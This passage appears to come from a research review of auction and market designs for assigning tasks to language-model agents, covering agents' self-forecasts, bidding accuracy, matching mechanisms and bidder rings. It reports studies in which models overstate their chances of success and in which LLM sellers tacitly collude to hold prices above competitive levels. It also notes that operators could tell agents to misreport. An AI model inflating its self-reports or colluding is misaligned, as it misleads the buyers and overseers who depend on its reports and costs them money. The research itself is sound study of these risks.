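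With the card, the average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%. The calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast and success rate across groups of similar forecasts, fell from 10.7 to 6.2 percentage points. But the forecasts were still slightly worse than always stating the average, and the mean profit in the simulated auctions fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task. The card also shifted work from Gemini towards the OpenAI models. In their blog post *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Fradkin and Krishnan explain that the card gave the models information about their overall ability but too little about particular tasks.

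### A live market against a central router

Fradkin and Krishnan also had the six models compete for 50 of the tasks. Each model bid a price and stated its probability of success. A program scored the bids by their expected gain, with a penalty for possible failure, and gave the task to the highest-scoring bidder. If the first attempt failed, a different model could try. The experimenters paid all the running costs, so the models were not risking an operator's money.

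In the first run, the market solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone under the same limits. To test whether the bidding or the variety of models was responsible, the researchers replaced the bidding rule with a central router. GPT-5.2-pro assigned the work after reading the task descriptions, cost hints and summaries of each model's record. The router solved 27 tasks, and a new run of the market solved 23. The researchers attribute the market's drop mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more of the work and often failed.

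They warn against reading much into these numbers. The same market solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in another, a larger gap than that between the market and the router. A market in which models adjusted their bids using their past records solved 28, which is also within this variation between runs. The comparison gives no evidence that bidding beat central assignment, but it is too small to show that the router was better.

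The working environment mattered more than the allocation method. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same tasks when it could run tests and revise its repairs, which the live market did not allow. In another setup with twice the time limit, it solved 35 but used 321 million tokens, compared with 5.8 million for the first market run.

### Which models learn from failure?

An agent that starts out overconfident might correct itself after a few failures. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this with simulated work contracts. A model could accept or decline each programming task, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for an incorrect one. It saw nine contracts in sequence, with a full record of earlier results. Its prompt included advice to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

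The experiment used 512 such sequences. Half the tasks came from a set that all the tested models could solve and half from a set that none could, with small changes for two models added later. A model that accepted or declined every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to make much larger profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and still earned about nothing. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. After nine contracts, every model still predicted success on more than half the tasks, although each could complete only half of them.

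The successful models mostly learned to accept less work and did not get much better at recognizing which tasks they could do. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, the same rate as a perfect forecaster, but it was no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Its profit rose because it declined the tasks it was least confident of completing, and even a weak forecaster fails those more often than the rest.

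Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities. The models accepted contracts when their confidence exceeded a fairly consistent threshold, and they were somewhat risk-averse. In this experiment, bad decisions came mainly from bad forecasts. Better payments alone would not have corrected those forecasts.

Two other experiments in the study tested forecasts without contracts. On 1,140 short programming tasks, every model overestimated its success rate. Most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance, but newer and larger models were not generally better at it, except within the Claude family. On longer repair tasks, the models updated their forecasts after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. A buyer that relied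 on these forecasts to cancel failing jobs would often let them continue.

In the short tasks and the contract experiment, the models had to answer without first reasoning at length, so that they would not solve the task before giving a forecast. This could have made their forecasts worse, but in the longer tasks, the models that reasoned did not forecast any better than the others.

### Newer models and harder tasks

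In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes to software than SWE-bench Lite. A second agent built on the same model inspected the code and estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after seeing the finished repair.

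GPT succeeded 35% of the time, Gemini 22% and Claude 27%. After seeing the finished repairs, the estimating agents predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, respectively. Gemini's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%. In *MarketBench*, the same model family's forecasts had averaged 93% on tasks it solved 81% of the time, so its confidence did not fall when the tasks became much harder.

Kaddour and colleagues measured how well the agents' forecasts distinguished successes from failures by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Before the attempt, the scores were 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. After the agents had seen the finished repair, the scores fell to 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. With only 100 tasks, these drops could be due to chance, but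 seeing the repair didn't help much. One possible reason is that a plausible-looking repair reassures the agent reviewing it.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the calibration error from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount for good and bad repairs. A simple statistical adjustment of the original forecasts reduced GPT's calibration error much further, to 1 percentage point. But this adjustment does not change the order of the forecasts, so GPT's good and bad repairs remained as hard to tell apart as before.

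Comparing different models' predictions may not expose the error either. Before the attempts, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these unanimous predictions were correct. If bidders misjudge the same tasks, their agreement is weak evidence that a task is feasible.

The models in these studies are at least about a year old, and the much stronger models released since may make better forecasts. However, in these experiments, models that were better at tasks were not reliably better at predicting their own performance, so a platform should test the two abilities separately.

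### Adjusting the bids

*Agora*, the auction that Zhou and colleagues built for single reasoning steps, adjusts each agent's stated confidence before assigning a task. Agents state their confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and the platform converts it into an estimated chance of success using results from earlier tasks with known answers. It groups similar tasks together, so the same number can convert to different estimates for a geometry problem and a coding problem. If the platform later learns whether answers were correct, it can keep updating the conversion. The task goes to the agent with the best combination of adjusted confidence and cost.

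For one model, Grok 4.1, the adjustment reduced the calibration error from 22.2 to 2.3 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues also compared the auction with and without the adjustment. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except for SPIQA, where they are percentages of answers that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

| Test | Single strong model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with adjusted confidence |
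|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about figures in papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

The auction beat the single model on all five tests with the adjustment, but did worse on four of them without it. Some of the gains are weak evidence, however. AIME has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The MMLU-Pro result relied on feedback from the true answers, which a real buyer usually lacks. Without that feedback the auction scored 70.7, still 2.6 points above the single model. On SciCode the adjusted auction barely beat the single model, probably because the platform had learned the adjustment from competition programming.

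Correcting confidence seems to have helped more in *Agora* than in *MarketBench* because *Agora*'s models had different strengths. On SPIQA, Grok found the relevant figure 85% of the time and Qwen 67%, but Qwen was better at the reasoning that followed. The auction gave Grok 81% of the search steps and Qwen about a third of the reasoning steps. Knowing which agent was generally better at a type of work was enough to produce a gain. In *MarketBench*, all six models had similar success rates on one type of work, so a better allocation depended on predicting success on individual tasks.

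The agents in *Agora* earn nothing, so they have no reason to work around the adjustment, but agents with paying operators might. If a platform reduces every claim by a fifth, an agent that believes its chance is 0.7 can offset the reduction by claiming 0.875. The platform would then have to adjust again, and honest reporting would no longer be the agent's best strategy.

### Scoring auctions and track records

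A scoring auction ranks bids by price and by qualities such as speed and reliability. Buyers already use such auctions in procurement, and Fradkin and Krishnan propose them for AI agents. Their quality score would combine how accurate an agent's past forecasts were, how well it did on similar tasks and how often independent checks accepted its work. A cheap but unreliable agent could then lose to a more expensive one that forecasts accurately. They have not tested the full design.

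*DART* (2026), a framework for cooperation among language-model agents, includes a simpler score. It takes how well an agent's skills match the task, adds that match multiplied by the agent's past reliability, and subtracts a penalty for being busy. The framework then picks an agent at random, favoring higher scores, which gives less proven agents a chance. But luck plays a large part. If match, reliability and workload all range from 0 to 1, the best possible agent is only about 2.7 times as likely to get the task as the worst possible one.

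A buyer that hires the agent with the best track record is also partly rewarding luck when the records are short. If six agents each have a true success rate of 0.7, their measured rates over 21 jobs have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the best of the six averages about 0.82. After 2,100 jobs each, the best would average only 0.71.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version that scores best on a small test. With 16 test questions, the best version's real advantage over the average one was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Shrinking the measured advantages towards zero reduced the error in their average from 5.0 percentage points to no more than 0.6. However, the estimates from single runs were imprecise, and stricter rules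 for accepting a new version did not reliably improve the final result.

A platform can similarly pull each agent's success rate toward the market average by adding imaginary jobs at that average to its record. Suppose the average is 70% and the platform adds 20 such jobs to every record. A newcomer that has completed three jobs out of three gets a score of 74%, while an established agent that has completed 160 out of 200 gets 79%. This protects buyers from lucky newcomers but also makes it harder for a newcomer that really is better to win work.

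Reusing the same test also inflates estimates of ability. After many rounds of rewriting, Hu and Tang's systems scored 13 to 20 points higher on a reused 16-question test than on new questions. The gap was 1 to 5 points when the reused test had 256 questions. If a market certified agents with one fixed benchmark, operators would have an incentive to tune their agents to it, and the certificate would increasingly overstate what the agents can do. Fresh questions remove this bias on average, but a fresh test of 64 questions still left individual estimates of improvement off by about 6 points.

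Records also apply only to the kind of work that produced them. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 81% on SWE-bench Lite but only 22% on SWE-bench Pro. An operator could exploit this by building a good record on easy jobs before bidding for hard ones. A reader of the *Agent, Know Thyself!* post commented that models change often, so records need to identify the model version they describe. Pooling results across buyers gives a platform more evidence. In an example from Ramchurn and colleagues, a buyer that has hired an agent ten times can learn from another buyer's fifty jobs with the same agent. All these methods assume that operators cannot erase a bad record by returning under a new name.

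### Training agents to forecast

Another remedy is to improve agents' forecasts of their own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to finish its task. After each attempt, the training rewarded the model for confidence that matched the outcome.

In simulated household tasks, the calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to below 12, and the model completed tasks as successfully as before. Its early forecasts also became better at separating successes from failures, improving by 0.05 to 0.10 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

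In a second experiment, which used recorded attempts, the scores rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. Part of this gain came from the number of steps taken and the length of the output, which predicted the result at least as well as the trained confidence in two of the environments. After Hathidara removed their influence, the scores were still between 0.63 and 0.81, so the model had learned more than these two signals.

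Most of the improvement in the household tasks came from the trained model's ability to recognize, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognizing hard tasks early is the more useful skill for bidding, because an agent must bid before it starts work. Hathidara's training did not involve auctions. Without outcome-based fines, an operator that earns money by winning auctions could just as easily train its agent to sound confident.

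## Do language-model agents bid the way the proofs assume?

An agent can bid badly even when it knows its costs exactly. To separate bidding errors from forecasting errors, experimenters tell each agent what an item is worth to it and then look at its bid. Under a truthful mechanism, a profit-maximizing agent should bid that value.

### Sealed bids

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, last revised September 2026) compared five language models with human bidders. In each auction, three copies of one model bid to buy an item. Each copy had its own randomly drawn value for the item and an instruction to maximize expected profit.

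The table shows the average distance between the actual bid and the theoretically best one, as a percentage of the average best bid. In the first-price auction, the best bid is two thirds of the bidder's value, and in the others it is the value itself. In the last two columns, the three bidders' values share a common component, so they tend to be high or low together. The human figures are rough because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from averages published in older experiments.

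| Bidder | First-price | Second-price | Second-price, related values | Clock, related values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 24.8% | 5.6% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | 8.0% | too few bids |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% | no bids |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 53.1% | too few bids |

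GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly in the sealed auctions. Today's leading models also reason this way, so it is probably the best guide to how they would bid. Llama-3-8B, a small model, made bids that were off by more than half, even where bidding honestly was the best strategy.

The other three models made errors roughly as large as humans do, but often in the opposite direction. In second-price auctions, 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value and only 6% were below. GPT-4o bid within 2% of its value 31% of the time, and 81% of its other bids were too low. Gemini's errors were all underbids, while Claude's were mostly overbids.

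In a task auction, a bidder with GPT-4o's habit would ask for more than a task costs and miss some profitable work, while a bidder with the human habit would win some work at a loss.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two small Llama models in an auction designed for Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for delegating work between agents. They call it a VCG auction, which for a single item is the same as a second-price auction. In their standard example, three bidders value the item at 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the bidder who valued it at 90 won every time. With Llama 4 Scout, that bidder bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

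This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The inaccurate model lost nothing because its rival bid 65, and any bid from 75 to 100 would have won at the same price. If the rival had bid 85, a bid of 75 would have missed a profitable purchase. Llama 4 Scout also looked less honest than it was in an early run, because the program that read its answers recorded the first number instead of the final bid.

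Albayaydh and Zhao also propose a checker that blocks messages that break the auction's rules. For example, it would stop a bid from reaching rivals before the auction closes, or stop a bidder from changing its bid afterwards. It cannot verify that a bid matches the agent's true value, because that value is private.

### Making honesty obvious

Bidding honestly is the best strategy in a sealed second-price auction, but a bidder has to work through hypothetical cases to see why. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a bidder might first depart from honesty, its worst possible result from staying honest is at least as good as its best possible result from departing.

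The sealed auction fails this test. Suppose agent A can do a task for $30. If it bids $30, it might lose and earn nothing. If it bids $45 and its only rival bids $100, it wins, is paid $100 and earns $70. Bidding $30 would also earn $70 against that rival, and would do at least as well as bidding $45 against any other, but A can see this only by comparing the two bids against each possible rival bid.

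A clock auction passes this test. The price starts high and falls, agents drop out, and the last one left does the task for the price at which its final rival dropped out. If agents A, B and C have costs of $30, $50 and $70, C leaves at $70, B leaves at $50, and A gets the task for $50, as in the sealed auction. At any price above $30, leaving earns A nothing, while staying cannot lose it money as long as it leaves at $30. Below $30, staying can only lead to a loss or no sale, so A only has to compare the current price with its cost.

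Shah and colleagues tested the buying version of the clock auction, in which the price rises. The clock reduced GPT-4o's average error from 10.7% to 0.8%, a bigger improvement than people show. Claude's error fell from 9.6% to 5.7%. Gemini's fell from 8.0% to 1.3% in a second version of the clock, which hid rivals' exits. The Claude and Gemini results are based on only 46 usable bids each.

GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy in every clock auction but made no bids, because it never went through the price steps.

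Describing a sealed-bid auction as a clock auction was a much less reliable way to get truthful bids than running a clock auction. Shah and colleagues told the models to think of their sealed bid as an automatic exit price, without changing the actual rules. The share of GPT-4o's bids within 2% of its value rose from 28% to 45%. Claude's share fell from 28% to 7%, although its average error shrank slightly because it went from overbidding to mild underbidding. Gemini's share fell from 62% to 37%, and its average error nearly doubled, from 5.0% to 9.3%. Shah and colleagues point out that Gemini was already close to truthful and had little room to improve, but that doesn't explain why its bids got worse.

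### Honesty that does not follow incentives

If incentives made models honest, models should be more honest under rules that reward honesty. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested this in markets that pair participants without prices. They framed one problem as hiring, as high-school admissions and as the allocation of nursery places.

One of the mechanisms was deferred acceptance. Applicants propose to their favourite place, each place keeps its best applicant so far, and rejected applicants propose to their next choice until there are no more rejections. Applicants cannot gain by misstating their preferences. An efficiency-adjusted version reduces waste but loses that guarantee. A third mechanism, top trading cycles, lets participants exchange their places in closed loops and keeps the guarantee.

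Language models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did under both standard and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. But top trading cycles did not always produce more truthful reporting than the efficiency-adjusted version, even though agents can gain by lying under the latter. Experiments with people had also found high rates of truthful reporting under the efficiency-adjusted version. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that the theory is a useful but incomplete guide. They also found that the mechanisms generally produced more stable and efficient pairings than free negotiation between the agents.

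Some of this honesty may be habit or obedience to the instructions. It helps the buyer, but an operator could change it with one line in a prompt. A truthful payment rule is still useful with habitually honest agents because it gives their operators no reason to tell them to misreport their bids.

### When the best bid depends on rivals

In many markets, honesty is not the best strategy, and efficiency depends on how well the participants bargain. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own limit price. They posted offers in random order, and a trade happened when one side met the other's price. In theory, six units should trade at $2.00.

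Smith's human traders came close to this within five rounds, by which point the typical gap between their prices and $2.00 was 3.5%. In ten repetitions with each model, the average gap in the last round was 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three markets achieved 91%, 67% and 72% of the possible gains from trade, respectively.

The larger GPT model did worse than the smaller one because its agents held out for better prices. They improved their offers one cent at a time and completed an average of only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round. They were instructed to maximize profit but given no guidance on weighing a better price against the risk of no deal, which may have encouraged the haggling. Struski and colleagues warn that high prices are weaker evidence of collusion if models fail to reach competitive prices on their own.

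Models also struggle when rivals' bids contain information about what an item is worth. In Shah and colleagues' auctions for an item with the same unknown value for everyone, GPT-5-mini's average error was 14.8% under second-price rules and 30.2% under first-price rules. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports that ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid too aggressively in such auctions when their own value estimates were high, and so overpaid. Feedback from earlier auctions reduced the problem, whereas Shah and colleagues found no meaningful learning in their repeated sealed-bid auctions. When rivals bid this aggressively, the textbook equilibrium bid may no longer be the best reply, even for a perfectly rational agent.

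In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Visa's research group, a language model competes with three rule-based sellers for 24 simulated customers. In each of about 80 rounds, the model offers every customer one of 125 product versions at a price it chooses. Each customer picks the offer that leaves it best off. The winning seller is paid the price it offered, so the benchmark tests pricing skill rather than honesty.

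Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most, $2,976 per game, by winning 68% of sales at an average profit of $2.39. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78% but earned only $2,614, because it charged too little. Even the best model made less than a third of the profit that perfect hindsight would have allowed. Nine of the 21 model settings earned less than Thompson sampling, a simple statistical method that learned only from its wins and losses.

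GPT-5.4 earned $266 with its reasoning turned off and $1,936 with it set to high. Partway through the game, half the customers changed their preferences without warning. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had improved fastest until then, were among the worst at adapting.

These results weaken the case for first-price auctions made by Trivedi and colleagues, who found small efficiency losses when they assumed that an equilibrium solver computed the bids. But low profits do not necessarily mean that the wrong agent gets the work. An agent that charges the buyer too little may still be the best one for the task.

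Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from differences in auction rules. The reasoning model in Shah and colleagues' tests bid almost exactly right when one bid was clearly best given its own value, but made large errors when it had to allow for what rivals knew. Errors also varied by model, from 0.2% to 54.9% in the second-price auction under identical prompts and rules. Some differences between studies remain unexplained. Llama 3.1 8B bid fairly close to its true value in Albayaydh and Zhao's auction, while Llama-3-8B bid far from its own in Shah and colleagues'. The two studies used different model versions, prompts and values, any of which could be responsible.

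### Preferences that change with the prompt

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) raises the more fundamental objection that a language model may rank two outcomes one way under one prompt and the opposite way under another. Guo claims to prove that VCG therefore fails because, whatever the payments, there are prompts under which some agent does better by lying.

Suppose, for example, that agents G and H have to divide a bug fix and a set of tests between them. Under one prompt, G's costs are $4 for the fix and $6 for the tests. Under a second prompt, they are $8 and $4. H's costs are $6 for the fix and $3 for the tests, and either agent would need $20 to do both jobs. The cheapest allocation gives G the fix if G reports its costs under the first prompt, and the tests if it reports its costs under the second.

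Guo's proof considers an agent that has the first prompt but reports the costs of the second. The proof evaluates both outcomes under the first prompt, so the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. The second prompt only supplies a false report, and the ordinary VCG theorem already covers any such report.

The proof finds that lying is profitable because its payment has the wrong sign, so agents are charged for working, and nobody would run an auction that way. Under the correct rule, G receives the lowest total cost possible without G, minus H's cost in the chosen allocation. If G is honest, it does the fix, receives $20 − $3 = $17, and earns $13 after its $4 cost. If it lies, it does the tests, receives $20 − $6 = $14, and earns $8 after its $6 cost. With the sign reversed, G would pay $17 if honest and $14 if it lied, so lying would reduce its total loss from $21 to $20.

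A problem remains if the prompt changes between the bid and the work. Suppose G bids under the second prompt and then does the tests under the first. Its bid was honest at the time, but it earns $8 instead of $13, and the two jobs cost $12 in total instead of $7. VCG cannot prevent this because it relies on stable preferences.

One reply is that the VCG theorem should be applied to the operator rather than the agent, because the operator pays the computing bill and keeps the earnings. If the work really costs the operator $4 and $6, the second prompt has made its agent misreport those costs, and the operator does best by choosing a prompt that gets the real costs reported. The reply also fits Guo's main example, an AI assistant that interprets regulations for a company, its regulators and its auditors. The prompts conflict because the three parties want different things, and an auction can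 treat each party as a separate bidder with a stable aim.

I find this reply convincing for agents with an attentive operator, but it changes what the theorem guarantees.

 It establishes which bids operators should want, not which bids their agents will make.

Guo's own measurements suggest that ordinary mistakes are a bigger problem than changes of preference caused by prompts. In 500 strategic games, four older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, departed in 11% to 19% of cases from the best play they could have found by looking two steps ahead. Prompt-induced changes of preference added only 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points. Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms that offer an agent a task at a fixed price, which it can accept or refuse. This choice requires little foresight, and the agent's preferences need to stay stable only briefly. Even so, Guo estimates that about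 one in six of GPT-4's actions might be wrong, and considers that acceptable only when the stakes are low.

### Would operators notice?

Operators can correct bad bidding only if they notice it, and Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they will. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them in four parallel markets. The agents negotiated freely, without an auction. In two of the markets, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

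For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than Haiku, in markets where the median price was $12. The employees did not seem to notice, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The choice of model affected prices more than instructions to bargain aggressively, which had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices.

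People who have made only a few deals have little to compare them with, but a firm that runs thousands of task auctions can check its agent's bids against the computing bills.

### Predicting instead of asking

A platform can also rely less on what agents report. *IEMAS* predicts each agent's quality, speed and cost from the length of the request, the agent's current workload and how much of the conversation the agent has already processed. It updates these predictions after every job. It chooses the assignment with the greatest predicted value minus predicted cost, and charges clients VCG payments.

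The matching method always finds the exact optimum for the numbers it receives, which avoids the incentive problems of approximate VCG. But that assignment is efficient only if the predictions are right, and on average they were off by about 10% for response time, 9% for cost and 7% for quality.

The other guarantees also depend on the predictions. *IEMAS* includes a proof that the platform never pays out more than it collects, but the proof uses predicted costs. If the platform expects a job to cost $2, charges the client $2.50 and then owes the agent $3, it loses 50 cents. The proof of truthfulness also assumes that the client's value for each match is correct. A client that knows the platform overrates an agent might do better by misstating its preferences to get a different one.

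That proof covers only the clients. *IEMAS* assumes that agents report their costs honestly, because the platform can count the tokens they use. But a token count does not show whether the price per token reflects what the operator pays, so an operator that sets its own price could still exaggerate its costs.

In the routing tests, the system's average cost on one set of multi-turn conversations was 27% below that of the cheapest of five alternatives, largely because it kept sending each conversation to an agent that had already processed the earlier turns. On a second set, with longer contexts, it cost 3% more than the cheapest alternative. The test of honest bidding was more limited. It used four simulated bidders, not language models, and each followed a fixed strategy for 100 rounds: one bid honestly, one always bid high, one always bid low and one bid at random. The honest bidder earned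 the most.

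## Can bidders collude, and do AI agents do it?

A second-price auction makes honesty the best strategy only for an agent that acts alone. Suppose agents A, B and C again have costs of $30, $50 and $70, and the reserve price is $100. If all three bid honestly, A wins and the buyer pays $50. If A and B form a bidding ring and B doesn't bid, A still wins with a bid of $30, but the lowest losing bid is now C's, so the buyer pays $70. If C also joins the ring and doesn't bid, there is no losing bid, so the buyer pays the reserve price of $100.

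A does the work at a cost of $30 in all three cases, so the task still goes to the right agent. The buyer pays an extra $20 with the ring of two and an extra $50 with the ring of three. A's own bid is honest throughout, so it doesn't reveal the collusion.

### How a ring holds together

A ring has to decide which member will win and how to share the extra money. *Collusive Bidder Behavior* describes rings that settle this in a "knockout" auction among their members. In *Bidder collusion*, Marshall and Marx (2006) prove that a ring can also settle it before the main auction. In their model, an item is sold to the highest bidder, but the same reasoning applies when tasks go to the lowest bidder.

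Each member reports its cost to an organizer. The member with the lowest cost bids honestly in the auction and pays the organizer what the runner-up could have expected to earn as the ring's only bidder. The organizer gives every member an equal share of the average payment. If A and B expect C to bid $70, B could have earned $20 on its own, so A pays $20. If that is also the average payment, each member gets $10 back. A ends up with $30 instead of the $20 it would earn in honest competition, and B gets $10 for not bidding. B can't gain by claiming to have the lowest cost, because it would earn $20 in the auction but owe the $40 A could have earned.

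The members also have to keep to their agreement when they bid. In a second-price auction, B has no reason to break it, because A still bids $30. To win, B would have to underbid A and do the work at a loss. In a first-price auction, A is paid its own bid, so it has to bid close to $70 for the ring to profit. B can then bid $65, win, and keep $15. A can prevent this only by bidding below $50, which gives up the ring's profit.

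Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, concluded that cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed first-price auctions. Marshall and Marx confirm this difference for rings that can recommend bids but not control them, which can eliminate all competition among their members under second-price rules but not under first-price rules. A ring that controls its members' bids can do so under both. Software agents could give a ring that control by letting one program submit every member's bid, although a member could still cheat under first-price rules by bidding under another name.

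Rings can also give work to an agent that doesn't have the lowest cost. *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1988) finds that second-price rules greatly help a cartel even when its chosen winner is not its strongest bidder. Suppose it is B's turn to win, and B bids $1. A cannot profitably beat that bid, so B wins and is paid C's bid of $70. The work costs B $50, but would have cost A only $30. B risks losing $10 if an outsider bids $40.

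### Collusion without an agreement

Bidders that compete repeatedly may keep prices high without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose *n* agents can each do a task for $30, and all of them bid the $100 reserve price in a first-price auction that breaks ties at random. Each earns an average of $70/*n* per auction. An agent that bids $99.99 instead earns $69.99 in that auction. But if the others respond by bidding $30 from then on, it makes no further profit.

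Let *δ* be an agent's patience, meaning the value today of a dollar earned in the next auction. Keeping the price high pays if

(70/*n*) × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) ≥ 70,

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. The threshold is 0.5 for two bidders, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten, so collusion is harder to sustain among many bidders. The $70 cancels out. A lower reserve price therefore makes this kind of collusion less lucrative but no less stable.

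Patience, *δ*, also reflects the chance that the bidders will meet again. If each auction has a 10% chance of being the last, *δ* is at most 0.9. Agents that bid against one another hundreds of times a day could have a *δ* very close to 1, so in theory even a hundred bidders could sustain a high price. They would still have to settle on that price without talking and notice when someone undercut it. If undercutting goes unnoticed for two auctions, the cheat profits twice, and the condition becomes *δ*² ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. For two bidders, this raises the minimum *δ* from 0.5 to about 0.71.

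The payment rule also affects collusion. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Fabra, 2003) compares two ways of buying many identical units from bidders with limited capacity. A uniform auction pays every winner the highest accepted bid, while a discriminatory auction pays each winner its own bid. Suppose a buyer needs 15 identical tasks done, and agents X and Y can each do ten at no cost. Under uniform pricing, suppose X bids $1 and Y bids $100. X does ten tasks and Y does five, all at $100. X can't gain by changing its bid, and if Y undercut X, it would do ten tasks at $1 each. With demand fixed, this high price is stable even in a single auction. Under discriminatory pricing, both agents would have to bid $100 to keep the price there, and they would split the work. Either could then take ten tasks by bidding a cent less. Fabra proves that uniform pricing can support higher collusive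 profits than discriminatory pricing in repeated auctions, even when buyers purchase less as the price rises.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated bidders that use Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error how much each action tends to earn. Without reasoning about punishment, these bidders colluded tacitly in first-price auctions. They did not collude in second-price auctions, which is the reverse of the result for rings. In a first-price auction, a bidder does best by beating its rival by the smallest possible step, and this makes it easier for the programs to return to collusive bids after a period of experimenting.

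### How language models set prices

In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, Tolety (2025) tested several language models in repeated Dutch auctions where they could not communicate. In a Dutch auction for work, the payout on offer rises until somebody accepts it, so bidders gain if they all wait. Prices were systematically above the competitive level in small auctions but became competitive as the number of bidders grew, as Tolety's version of the patience threshold predicts. Some models converged on an obvious moment to accept, while others held out. The bidders compete to be paid, as in a task auction, but the results concern prices, not which agent is best suited to a job.

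In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of competition more closely, in a goods market where agents repeatedly set prices. All the agents used the same 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with prompts that told them to value future profits. The table shows the results beside the threshold from the simple auction above. That threshold is only a rough guide here, because the cheapest seller in this market does not win every customer.

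| Sellers | Threshold in the simple auction | Price above competitive level | Average rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3% | not within 1,000 |

The agents' prompts set their patience at 0.95, above every threshold in the table, yet five sellers failed to collude. They probably had trouble coordinating rather than resisting the temptation to undercut. A pair of agents told to care only about immediate profit priced at about the competitive level. For this model, that result answers the warning by Struski and colleagues that high prices may just mean a model is bad at competing.

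Differences between the agents weakened collusion in some cases. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one reduced the price increase from 22% to 10%, and hiding one agent's past prices from the other reduced it to 7%. Pairing the model with a smaller version of itself reduced it only to 21%, because the smaller one learned to follow the larger one's prices. GPT-5-mini colluded more strongly. Two patient copies priced 57% above the competitive level, and still 42% above it when only one could see the other's prices.

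### Messages, urgency and oversight

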